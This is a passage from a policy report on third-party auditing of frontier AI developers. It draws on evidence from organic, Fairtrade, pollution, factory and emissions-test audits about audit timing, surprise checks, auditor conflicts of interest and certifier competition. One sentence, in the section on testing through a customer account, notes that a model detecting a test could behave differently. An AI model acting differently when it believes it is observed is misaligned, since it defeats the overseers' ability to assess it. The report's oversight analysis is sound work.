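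Cost explains some of the reluctance to visit more often. *Adequacy of the overall control system* puts the average inspection fee at €900 to €1,000 per farm. Dabbert suggested that the Commission could consider fewer inspections for proven low-risk operators once effective risk-based systems existed. The 24-month gap between inspections in the 2018 regulation follows the same logic.

More surprise visits would be easier to justify if someone had measured what they achieve. Researchers tried in Germany in 2013, using figures that 23 organic certifiers had reported to the Federal Office for Agriculture and Food. The figures covered two serious sanctions: removing the organic label from an affected batch, and temporarily banning an operator from selling anything as organic. The researchers found few sanctions per operator, but could not tell whether most operators met the main requirements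 or certifiers were missing breaches.

This was largely due to the reporting system. The data were too aggregated to isolate the effect of unannounced audits, and they left out milder sanctions, which would have revealed smaller problems. The certifiers were also anonymous, so the researchers could not track whether a certifier's results changed from year to year when it made more unannounced visits.

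Even better totals would not have reliably shown what surprise visits achieve. A certifier that sends surprise inspectors to farms it already suspects will record many breaches on those visits, even if the same inspectors would have found them with two weeks' notice. And if surprise visits deter cheating, a certifier that makes many of them may record fewer breaches. A fair test would assign farms at random to announced or unannounced inspections of the same length and scope, then compare the findings. The German result therefore gives no reason to think that surprise is useless, but it does not show how large a quota of surprise visits should be.

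### A yearly audit and a year of new models

An AI developer may replace its main product several times between yearly audits, whereas a farm's fields and buildings change slowly. In 2025, Anthropic released new Claude models to the public on six dates. The table shows how much time would have passed between each release and the next yearly audit if audits were held every January 1 or every July 1.

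| Release in 2025 | Days until January 1, 2026 | Days until the next July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24 | 311 | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 22 | 224 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 5 | 149 | 330 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29 | 94 | 275 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 15 | 78 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24 | 38 | 219 |
| Average | 149 | 208 |

If changes arrive evenly through the year, the average wait for an audit is half the interval between audits, or six months for a yearly audit and three months for the six-monthly reports that the FRONTIER Act would require from IVOs. Reaching a conclusion then takes more time. FSC normally gives certifiers up to six months after the closing meeting to decide on a surveillance audit, which would raise the average delay under a yearly schedule to as much as a year.

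By January 1, 2026, newer versions had superseded four of the seven Claude models in the table. An auditor arriving that day could still check whether the company had followed its own safety framework for those four, and a finding that it hadn't would be useful for the future. But customers would already have been using the models for months. A developer that knew the audit date could also save its riskiest change for the week after the auditor left, and have almost a full year before the next audit.

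A developer can use a model internally before selling it, or weaken a safeguard on an existing model without giving it a new name. An audit schedule built around public launches would miss both.

### What a surprise inspection of an AI developer could be

An inspector who walked unannounced into an AI company's office would mostly see people at computers, so it is more useful for auditors to withhold advance notice of which records, people and systems they will ask for. FLOCERT already works this way in some cases. Its remote unannounced audits, which it uses mainly to check allegations, begin with a phone call. The auditor tells the company which documents to send, and the company must send them by a set deadline or risk suspension.

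An AI auditor could likewise draw decisions at random and ask for the full file on each by the end of the day. Suppose a developer made 200 decisions in a year to release a model, change a safeguard or grant someone access to a dangerous capability, and broke its own rules in ten of them. If the auditor drew 20 at random, it would have about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten. The developer would have to keep all 200 files in order, or forge them in advance, because it could not know which ones the auditor would choose. The method depends on a complete list of decisions, so the auditor would have to check that none were missing.

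Interviews could work the same way. Fairtrade auditors interview workers privately about pay and overtime, in a way that keeps managers from identifying who said what. An AI auditor could pick engineers from the staff list on the morning of the visit and ask whether anyone had pressed them to finish a safety test early. A company could still coach its whole staff beforehand, as workers on certified tea estates have described, but coaching hundreds of engineers carries a risk that one of them will mention it.

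Auditors with permanent access to a developer's logs would not need to set a date for a visit. Fairtrade has a modest version of this in Fairtrace, a platform on which certified organisations report their trades. Software screens the reported transactions every day for possible problems, and a trader's auditor can examine the full data set instead of a sample. An AI auditor might have permanent read-only access to records of training runs, safety test results and changes to safeguards. However, the developer writes these logs and could falsify them. Fairtrade trading partners report and verify the same transactions, so a false entry may conflict with another organisation's. An AI auditor would want a similar outside check, such as a cloud provider's record of the computing power the developer used.

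Auditors could also test the public product through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer. This would show whether customers get the safeguards described in the audit file, although a model that detects a test could still behave differently.

Any quota for such inspections would need a different design from USDA's. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an auditor might have one client, or four. If 5% were rounded up to one visit a year, each of four clients would have a 25% chance of being inspected in a given year and a 76% chance over five years. An auditor with a single client would inspect it every year, so only the date would be a surprise, and after the visit the developer could expect no other until the next year. A random draw each month, with a one-in-twelve chance of inspection, would also average one inspection a year, but an inspection one month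 would not make another less likely the next. About 35% of years would pass without an inspection, so the draw would have to supplement the regular audit.

### New models or fixed dates as the trigger

An audit that begins when a developer prepares a new model would avoid most of the delay in the table. Fairtrade similarly reviews a certificate holder's expansion without waiting for the next renewal. A certified coffee cooperative that wants to sell honey as Fairtrade must first get FLOCERT's confirmation. If new members produce the honey, FLOCERT must also carry out an audit before issuing the updated certificate.

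This gains time but makes audits less of a surprise, since a developer knows its own launch plans and can prepare for the auditor. If the launch has to wait for the audit, the auditor is also under pressure to finish quickly, because every extra week of questions costs the client money. Letting the launch go ahead and auditing within, say, 30 days would ease that pressure but leave users exposed in the meantime.

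Frequent launches also make it hard to audit every model fully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came out 16 days apart. An auditor who needed a month for each would still have been working on the first when the second appeared. Frequent full audits could easily lead auditors to copy most of the last report and check only what the developer says has changed.

Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic audits for matters that change slowly. Fixed dates also ensure an audit in a year without launches, when a company might be relying heavily on a model it has never released. A scheme could reasonably require audits both on fixed dates and at launches.

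The hard part is deciding which changes should trigger a full review. A public release is easy to observe, but the developer decides what to release and what to call it, so it could split one large improvement into several small updates that don't count as new models. A threshold based on computing power would be harder to evade, but it would miss changes that need little computing power and make a model much more dangerous, such as connecting it to laboratory equipment. A rule could combine several triggers, including a new training run above a set size, a marked rise in dangerous-capability scores, the removal of a safeguard and the first internal use of a model. The developer would have to report every such change, and the auditor would decide whether it needed a full review or a brief check. If the developer decided, it could avoid a full review by describing a new model as a minor update.

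## Do auditors report honestly when the audited company chooses and pays them?

Frequent audits and surprise visits achieve little if the auditor has a reason not to report what it finds. Organic farms and FSC forest managers choose and pay their certifiers, and AI developers in Illinois will choose and pay their auditors.

### What a failing report costs the auditor

An auditor that fails a client may lose that client's future fees, while one that wrongly passes a client may get caught. Leaving conscience aside, a false pass pays when

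q × V + c > p × L

V is the profit the auditor expects from the client's future business, and q is how much a failing report raises the chance that the client leaves. The auditor may also save an amount c by skipping checks. But it would lose L if someone exposed the false pass, which happens with probability p.

Suppose an auditor would earn $20,000 a year in profit from a client for five years, or $100,000 in total, and a failing report makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave. Skipping checks also saves the auditor $5,000. A false pass then gains the auditor $55,000 on average. If exposure would cost the auditor $1 million but has only a 2% chance of happening, the expected cost is $20,000, so the false pass is profitable. It becomes unprofitable if the chance of exposure rises above 5.5%. It is also unprofitable if the client cannot leave, because the auditor then gains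 only $5,000, which is less than the expected cost.

Auditors with few clients are harder to deter. Suppose an auditor's clients are all worth the same, and that if exposed it would lose all of them but nothing else. Ignoring c, an auditor with 100 clients gains from a false pass only if the chance of exposure is below 0.5%. An AI auditor might have four clients, and it would gain if the chance were below 12.5%. Fines and lawsuits would lower that threshold by adding to L.

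Some researchers doubt that auditors calculate like this. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that people who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If they are right, better incentives might do little to make auditors report more honestly.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested better incentives for auditors at 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

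The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

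With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers randomly moved about half the plants to a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agreed | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
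| Checks on the auditor's work | Very little oversight | Independent teams repeated 20% of the readings |

The independent teams came from engineering colleges that never audited these plants. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew these "back-checks" might happen but not where. Towards the end of the trial, the teams also back-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

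In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that band, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the ordinary system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported more plants just under the particle limit than the back-checks found.

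Better auditors do not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report compliance at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at one that had hired it. This is evidence against the view that incentives cannot overcome an auditor's bias.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was a modest 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the ordinary system. A few very dirty plants there account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

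The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Only plants that expected severe punishment therefore had reason to fear an honest report. An honest audit of an AI developer could likewise have little effect if a bad result has few consequences.

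Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial cannot show what random assignment would have achieved alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone checks a fifth of their work. If nobody checks, a well-paid auditor can take the fee without doing the work, or accept a bribe. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will be tempted to skip them.

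Two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks, may each have made reporting more accurate. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, but every reformed plant's auditor became eligible at once, so something else that changed that season could explain the rise. Auditors in the ordinary system also reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants, which the researchers treat as tentative evidence that back-checks helped on their own.

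Increasing inspections by the government's own staff achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report on the same project for its funder, describes a parallel trial that raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The estimated drop was about 0.1 standard deviations, so a small effect remains possible.

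The audit reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, against estimated benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution. The researchers call these figures far from definitive. They also note that the trial lasted only two years and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Evidence from 16,795 factory audits

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied a much larger set of audits but could not run a randomised experiment. Their data came from one big auditing company, which checked whether factories making clothes, toys, electronics and other goods followed the labour codes of the brands they supplied. Between 2004 and 2009, it carried out 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations each, such as a blocked fire exit or pay below the minimum wage.

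Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They recorded 4% fewer if someone on the team had audited the factory before. They recorded 0.14 more violations for each extra training course the team's best-trained member had taken, or about one more for every seven courses.

Payment therefore seems to matter, but the gender makeup of the team had an effect of similar size. Mixed-gender teams recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, a difference that a conflict of interest would not explain.

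Fewer recorded violations could also mean that there were fewer to find. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as industry or location. They also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix problems over time. A factory's second audit found nearly one violation fewer than its first. But if a brand asked a factory to start paying after its conditions had improved, the payment would look like the cause of the cleaner report. This explanation is less likely, though not ruled out, because the auditing company's staff said that brands usually decided who paid and did not base the decision on violations.

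The shorter lists of violations from returning auditors are harder to interpret. An auditor who has become friendly with the managers may leave violations out. One who found wage violations last time may concentrate on wages again and overlook a new fire hazard, without favouring anyone. Or the auditor may have learned which lapses are trivial, so the shorter list could be better. Likewise, trained auditors may notice more real problems or write down more minor ones. Nobody independently repeated these audits, as engineering colleges did for the audits in Gujarat, so the study shows that reports change with the payer and the auditor but not which reports were right.

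The Gujarat study shows that client-hired auditors can report falsely on a large scale, and that a package of reforms can prevent most of this false reporting. The factory audits suggest that client payment also affects reports in a large international business, but less strongly, possibly because brands also wanted to know what the auditors had found and could take their business elsewhere.

### The Delve allegations

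Many software companies obtain a SOC 2 report to reassure customers. In it, an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. A "Type II" report covers how the controls worked over a period, usually several months. The software company pays for the audit and often needs the report quickly to close a sale.

In March 2026, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing such audits, of helping clients fake them. The group alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company fabricated evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve denied this and said that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard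 templates.

Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, including the grammatical mistakes, with the company name changed. All 259 Type II reports stated that the company had had no security incidents. Cyber Matters considers that almost impossible, but the likelihood depends on how many such companies have an incident serious enough to report. The chance of 259 clean reports would be about two in a million if 5% did, but about 7% if only 1% did.

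Templates could explain much of the shared wording, but they would not excuse writing conclusions before the client had described its business, which the accusers also allege. The accusers are anonymous and Delve disputes their account, so the case is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat back-checks. It does point to a risk that the simple calculation leaves out. An audit firm that gets its clients through a middleman could lose dozens of them by failing one, because the middleman might send its business elsewhere.

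### Fee rules and rotation

A ban on result-dependent fees, like the one in Illinois, stops a developer from offering its auditor a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still hire someone else next year, so V doesn't change. Neither the Gujarat trial nor the factory study tested such a ban separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that even fixed pay from a central fund would do much by itself, since plants could still shop for a favourable auditor.

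Rotation limits how long an auditor can expect to keep a client. Short and colleagues recommend rotating the individual auditors who visit a factory, and their 4% figure gives some support for this. They also mention a stricter California rule that requires companies reporting greenhouse gas emissions to change their verification firm every six years.

But Gujarat's ordinary system already limited audit firms to three years with the same plant, and 29% of readings were still false. One likely reason is that each plant chose the replacement, so an auditor known for strictness would have struggled to find its next client.

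Rotation should work better if the client cannot end the appointment early. Suppose a developer had to keep the same auditor for four years and could not rehire it afterwards. The auditor would have no future fees from that developer to protect in the final year, and little reason to fear losing its fees before then. It might still want work from other developers, and because there are only a handful of them, they would soon learn how strict it had been. Nobody has tested this arrangement on AI developers.

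### Auditors assigned by government

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes taking part of the choice of auditor away from developers. Government examiners would carry out all the audits at first, because ARI believes no healthy market of IVOs exists yet. If the government later judged that enough qualified IVOs existed for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the final phase, two IVOs would examine each risk, one picked by the developer and one assigned by the government.

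If the two assessments differed markedly, a review would follow, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The second assessment resembles a Gujarat back-check, except that it covers the whole subject instead of a sample. An IVO tempted to go easy on its client would know that another auditor was assessing the same question. The comparison is less useful if both auditors rely on the same misleading documents from the developer, because they could then reach the same wrong answer.

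ARI's plan would route developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator. This would make secret bonuses harder to arrange, but an IVO would still earn its fee only if a developer picked it. ARI would also require rotation, restrict moves between IVOs and developers, and cap the share of an IVO's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap would have to be set carefully because the market is so small. If five developers paid equal fees and an IVO had no other income, each client would provide at least 20% of its revenue, even if the IVO worked for all five.

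Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* is closer to Gujarat in one respect, since it proposes that a fund run by an independent non-profit both select and pay the assessors. A single mandatory verifier would also prevent developers from threatening to go elsewhere. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes the IVO model, leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* accepts that a competitive market fits voluntary certification more naturally than it fits mandatory checks on catastrophic risks.

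Of the remedies proposed for AI, assigning auditors to developers has the best evidence behind it, provided that it comes with independent payment, an adequate fee and back-checks. The Gujarat trial did not show that assignment works without these measures, so it would not support a law that adopted assignment alone.

### Insurers in place of auditors

In an AI Frontiers essay, Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring every frontier developer to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's safety, set a premium and perhaps demand improvements. If the insurer was too lenient, it would have to pay the resulting claims, whereas an ordinary auditor might lose only some business.

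Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. The organization began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests themselves, which seems to count against his argument. He replies that a faulty appliance usually hurts the people who bought it, so they insist on proper testing. An AI system might harm someone who has never used it, so its customers would have less reason to care how well it was tested.

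Insurance also suits a product that changes often. Weil would have insurers reassess the premium whenever a developer undertakes a new frontier training run or releases a model's weights for anyone to download. An insurer that covers several developers might pay for safety work that no single developer would fund, because it would benefit from fewer claims across all of them. The institute's site, LawAI, makes a similar point about an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood.

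Weil acknowledges that the incentive fails for the largest disasters. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the insurer could pay at most $10 billion. The expected damage would be $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout would be $10 million, so the premium would reflect about 1% of the risk. Weil would keep public oversight of such risks and make insurers liable for false assessments. He also suggests awarding punitive damages for near misses and making all developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes.

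Insurers may also struggle with smaller risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers cannot see which AI models their clients use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security. This criticism mainly concerns businesses that use AI, and a frontier developer would be a big enough client to justify much closer scrutiny. But Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which is sympathetic to the idea, concedes that there are no good risk models for frontier systems.

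The case for insurance therefore rests on history and economic reasoning rather than a trial like the one in Gujarat. It also depends on claims arriving soon enough to make insurers assess risk carefully. An insurer could collect premiums on a badly judged risk for years before anything went wrong.

### Would an assigned auditor know enough?

Developers could object that an auditor they didn't choose may not understand their systems. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier model, and an outsider might need months to learn how a company trains and tests its models. A developer might also share more with an auditor it trusts. The factory study partly supports the point about skills, since better-trained teams recorded more violations.

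Duflo and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggest assignments of more than one year in complex fields where an auditor must first get to know the client. A government could also limit the random draw to auditors who had proved their competence in the relevant risk. In Gujarat, the researchers drew only from certified auditors, and more volunteered than they could use, probably because the work paid well. A law can require the developer to open its records to the assigned auditor, but it cannot make engineers volunteer information that nobody thinks to ask for, so an auditor they trust may keep some advantage.

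Weil's deeper objection to government supervision of IVOs is that officials who could reliably second-guess a verifier's technical judgement would have little need to outsource the work. ARI replies that the government can and must maintain that expertise, but probably cannot examine every developer and every risk continuously. Assigning verifiers requires less expertise than either argument implies. Officials need to know who is qualified, but they can then choose by lottery and have another outside team do the back-checks.

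Some back-checks should be easier with AI than with factories. A factory's pollution can change between visits, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker may get different readings. But if a developer had to keep an exact copy of each tested model, a second team could repeat the test months later. Repeating a random sample of the tests would often be enough. If an auditor had falsified five of 50 results, repeating ten tests at random would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of the false ones.

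The Gujarat evidence applies best to facts that someone can measure again, such as test scores and whether a safeguard was switched on. Judgements, such as weighing benefits against catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, are much harder to check with a second opinion. Auditors who earn a bonus for matching that opinion might only learn to guess what their colleagues will think.

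## Does competition between certifiers lower standards?

An organic farmer who disagrees with a certifier's ruling can apply to another of the nearly 80 that USDA accredits. Critics fear this leads to certifier shopping, with clients seeking out the most lenient certifier. If enough clients do this, strict certifiers lose business to lax ones. Others argue that a common standard sets how strict every certifier must be, leaving them to compete on fees, speed, service and reputation.

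Reputation restrains certifiers less when all their clients use the same label. Shoppers who see the USDA organic seal rarely notice who certified the farm, so one careless certifier damages public trust in all of them.

### The case for competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the fullest argument for competition in AI oversight. It proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Those companies would include Anthropic, which Jack Clark co-founded. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University. They expect competition to attract investment in new methods that they doubt the public sector would develop, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions.

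They expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on rigour, because each would have to achieve outcomes set by government to keep its licence. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. A regulator that found a cheaper way to meet it could win clients without making the roads more dangerous.

This requires a government with enough expertise to measure the outcomes and a realistic threat to suspend or revoke regulators' licences. The threat is realistic only if other regulators can take over the clients of one that loses its licence, so each field needs enough business to support several regulators. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might cap each regulator's share of the market. Companies must also be able to switch regulators fairly easily, but this lets them leave a strict one, so the plan relies heavily on the government noticing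 when a popular regulator is lax.

Lax regulators are hardest to tell from strict ones when the risks are catastrophic. Suppose each client of a lax regulator has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and each client of a strict one has a 0.1% chance. If each regulator has two clients, the lax one has about a 90% chance of a clean record after five years, and the strict one about 99%. Counting disasters would not reveal the difference in time.

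Hadfield and Clark use the example of preventing models from helping to make biological weapons. They would start with expert judgement, by having a government panel decide whether a regulator's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model can withstand the best available attempts to misuse it. The panel would refine its criteria with experience. Until it did, regulators that wanted to please their clients could argue for a generous reading of "high confidence".

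*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposes a voluntary version. A developer that opted in would have to meet a private body's published standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, it would gain protection from tort claims over harm that users caused by misusing its models. Ball wants government to license several private bodies, partly because he expects competition to limit how complicated and expensive regulation becomes. Some bodies might also specialise, for instance in models that anyone can download.

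Ball proposes a collective penalty to deter developers from shopping for the most lenient certifier. If the government found that a private body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and all of the body's clients would lose their legal protection. A developer that chose a lax body could therefore lose its protection after another client caused a major harm, which gives developers a reason to avoid bodies known to be lax.

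Ball calls this a "blunt instrument" and wants government to use it only for serious misconduct. But officials might hesitate to use it if that would expose two or three leading AI companies to lawsuits at once. Companies that expected officials to hesitate would have less to fear from choosing a lenient body.

The plan also depends on private bodies being independent of the industry, although they would have to draw much of their expertise from it. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from the bodies' boards and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. Government would investigate suspected negligence and periodically decide whether to renew each body's licence.

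Neither plan relies on the market alone to keep certifiers rigorous. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman argue that private governance cannot do what only government can. The most relevant evidence from other industries therefore comes from cases where certifiers compete under a common standard and an official supervisor.

### What organic farmers reported

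Before the federal organic rules took effect in 2002, some American certifiers competed by offering stricter standards. Many observers feared that a uniform standard would reverse this. Certifiers could no longer offer a tougher standard, but they could still attract clients by enforcing the common one loosely. For-profit and non-profit certifiers seemed most likely to do so because they relied heavily on fees.

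David Carter (2016), in *Public, Nonprofit, and For-Profit Sector Regulatory Approaches in Third-Party Regulatory Administration*, tested this with a survey of certified organic farmers across the United States. As the University of Utah researcher explains in a summary, *How the United States Regulates Organic Foods Effectively*, the country had 48 home-based certifiers, of which 20 were government bodies, 11 were non-profits and 17 were businesses. The survey asked farmers about four aspects of their certifier's behaviour:

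- how strictly it interpreted the rules
- how readily it imposed sanctions
- whether it let farmers fix problems before sanctioning them
- how much information and technical help it gave

The analysis accounted for differences between the farmers. The types of certifier were nearly identical on the three measures of strictness. The one notable difference was that for-profit certifiers gave more information and help than government ones.

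Carter concluded that certifiers competed through services instead. Government certifiers mostly limited themselves to certification, while non-profits added education and advocacy. For-profit certifiers tended to sell bundles, such as organic and gluten-free certification together. Farmers' own accounts are consistent with this. *Regulatee Choice in Certification Schemes* (Carter, 2017) found that their choice between types of certifier reflected how much they cared about reputation, services and supporting the organic movement. But a farmer who had chosen a certifier for its leniency might not admit it in a survey.

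The strictness results also rest on farmers' perceptions, and a farmer who has dealt with only one certifier has little to compare it with. More seriously, Carter compared types of certifier, not degrees of competition. Government certifiers also charge fees and can lose clients. If competition had made every certifier equally lenient, the survey would still have found no difference between the types. The survey is evidence against the fear that profit-seeking certifiers are laxer than public ones, but it cannot show how strict certifiers would be if farmers had no choice of certifier.

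In a separate study, Carter and colleagues collected notices of non-compliance that certifiers had sent to organic producers and processors, and found that most concerned administrative failings. The farms may have been following the rules on crops and animals, or certifiers may have found it easier to raise a missing record than a banned pesticide with a paying client.

The *Certifier Report* from the Cornucopia Institute, an advocacy group that defends traditional organic principles, is more critical. It contends that certifiers interpret the same rules differently and that profit and corporate influence sway some of them. Both accounts could be right, since each of Carter's categories could include a few lax certifiers without making the averages differ.

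According to the Cornucopia Institute's guide for farmers (2019), changing certifiers takes so much work that many long-standing organic farmers stay with the one they have, which limits shopping among certifiers. However, some certifiers set fees by a client's gross income, so they lose more in fees when a large farm leaves.

Cooperation between certifiers may also help maintain standards. Most certifiers existed before the federal programme, and many still work together through the Accredited Certifiers Association. *Coordinating intermediaries*, a study of that association and a similar one for inspectors, found that both train their members and help certifiers share knowledge with one another and with regulators. A certifier whose staff attend the same courses as its competitors' staff may find it harder to defend an unusually lenient reading of the rules.

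### Emissions tests in New York

Car emissions testing provides more direct evidence, because researchers can count how many rivals each tester has nearby. New York State licenses private garages and other businesses to test cars. It also sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. A garage therefore could not attract drivers with a discount, but it could attract them by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and repairs and servicing for one car could be worth more than $2,000 a year.

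*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010, where the average pass rate was 93%. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by roughly 0.09 percentage points after all adjustments for the car and neighbourhood, and by 0.07 to 0.12 points with fewer adjustments. This means that each rival led to about one more pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The first nearby rival had roughly three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

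Areas with more garages might have better-maintained cars, but other findings point to leniency. The sample included 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when more garages were nearby. Competition also had no detectable effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

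The clearest evidence is that competition raised pass rates mainly for cars whose test was easier to manipulate. A mechanic could erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also reset several indicators that became ready again only after substantial driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unready, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made the trick harder. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and hardly at all for the newer ones.

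Each nearby rival raised new garages' pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, against 0.07 for established garages. With no rival nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones by almost one percentage point. On these estimates, they became the more lenient group once they had five or more rivals.

New York's garages had a common standard, a computerised test and an active supervisor. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still had an effect, but removing one or two rivals would not have made most garages honest. The effect was small compared with the fraud that earlier researchers had estimated in older tailpipe tests, where between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed passed.

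Bennett and colleagues caution that fixed prices may have pushed garages to compete on leniency. Organic certifiers can compete on fees and services, which may partly explain why Carter found less cause for concern. AI auditors could also set their own fees, but price may matter little to their clients. A developer with $5 billion in revenue is unlikely to choose an auditor to save $500,000 if a bad report could delay a product worth far more.

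Competition need not lower standards in every market. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche. An AI auditor that specialised in biological risks would not lose much business to one that specialised in cybersecurity, whereas two auditors offering the same general assessment would compete more directly for clients.

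The difference between older and newer cars also suggests that competition would do the most damage to AI audits that give the auditor the most room to favor a client. An auditor has less room to do this when checking whether a developer kept its own promises, as in Illinois, than when weighing benefits against catastrophic risk, as under the FRONTIER Act.

### One certifier or many

Fairtrade avoids certifier shopping by having only one certifier, FLOCERT, though a cooperative could still abandon Fairtrade for a different label. FLOCERT would lose little revenue if a typical cooperative did so. Its *Driving fairness in global trade* (2025) reports nearly 6,000 customers and sales of €20 million in 2024, an average of about €3,300 per customer.

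But FLOCERT depends heavily on Fairtrade. Its glossary defines "Fairtrade" as including FLOCERT, along with Fairtrade International and the producer networks. If FLOCERT's auditors found child labour on a large share of certified cocoa farms, reporting it fully would embarrass the label that provides most of FLOCERT's audits. Keeping quiet would be worse for both organisations if a journalist later uncovered it, so FLOCERT also has a reason to be strict. Which consideration prevails probably depends on how likely outsiders are to investigate.

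With a single certifier, leniency is also harder to detect. If ten certifiers audit similar forests and one records half as many breaches as the others, a supervisor can ask why. Fairtrade has no second certifier to compare with FLOCERT. If FLOCERT performed badly, Fairtrade could not simply dismiss it, because nobody else could take over 6,000 customers the next day, whereas FSC can drop a certifier and send its clients to others.

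FSC and Fairtrade differ in many other ways, including the industries they cover and the length of their certificates, so comparing their overall records would not settle which arrangement is better. FSC's arrangement depends more on supervision because its certifiers can win clients by being lenient and have a reason to do so.

### Who supervises the certifiers?

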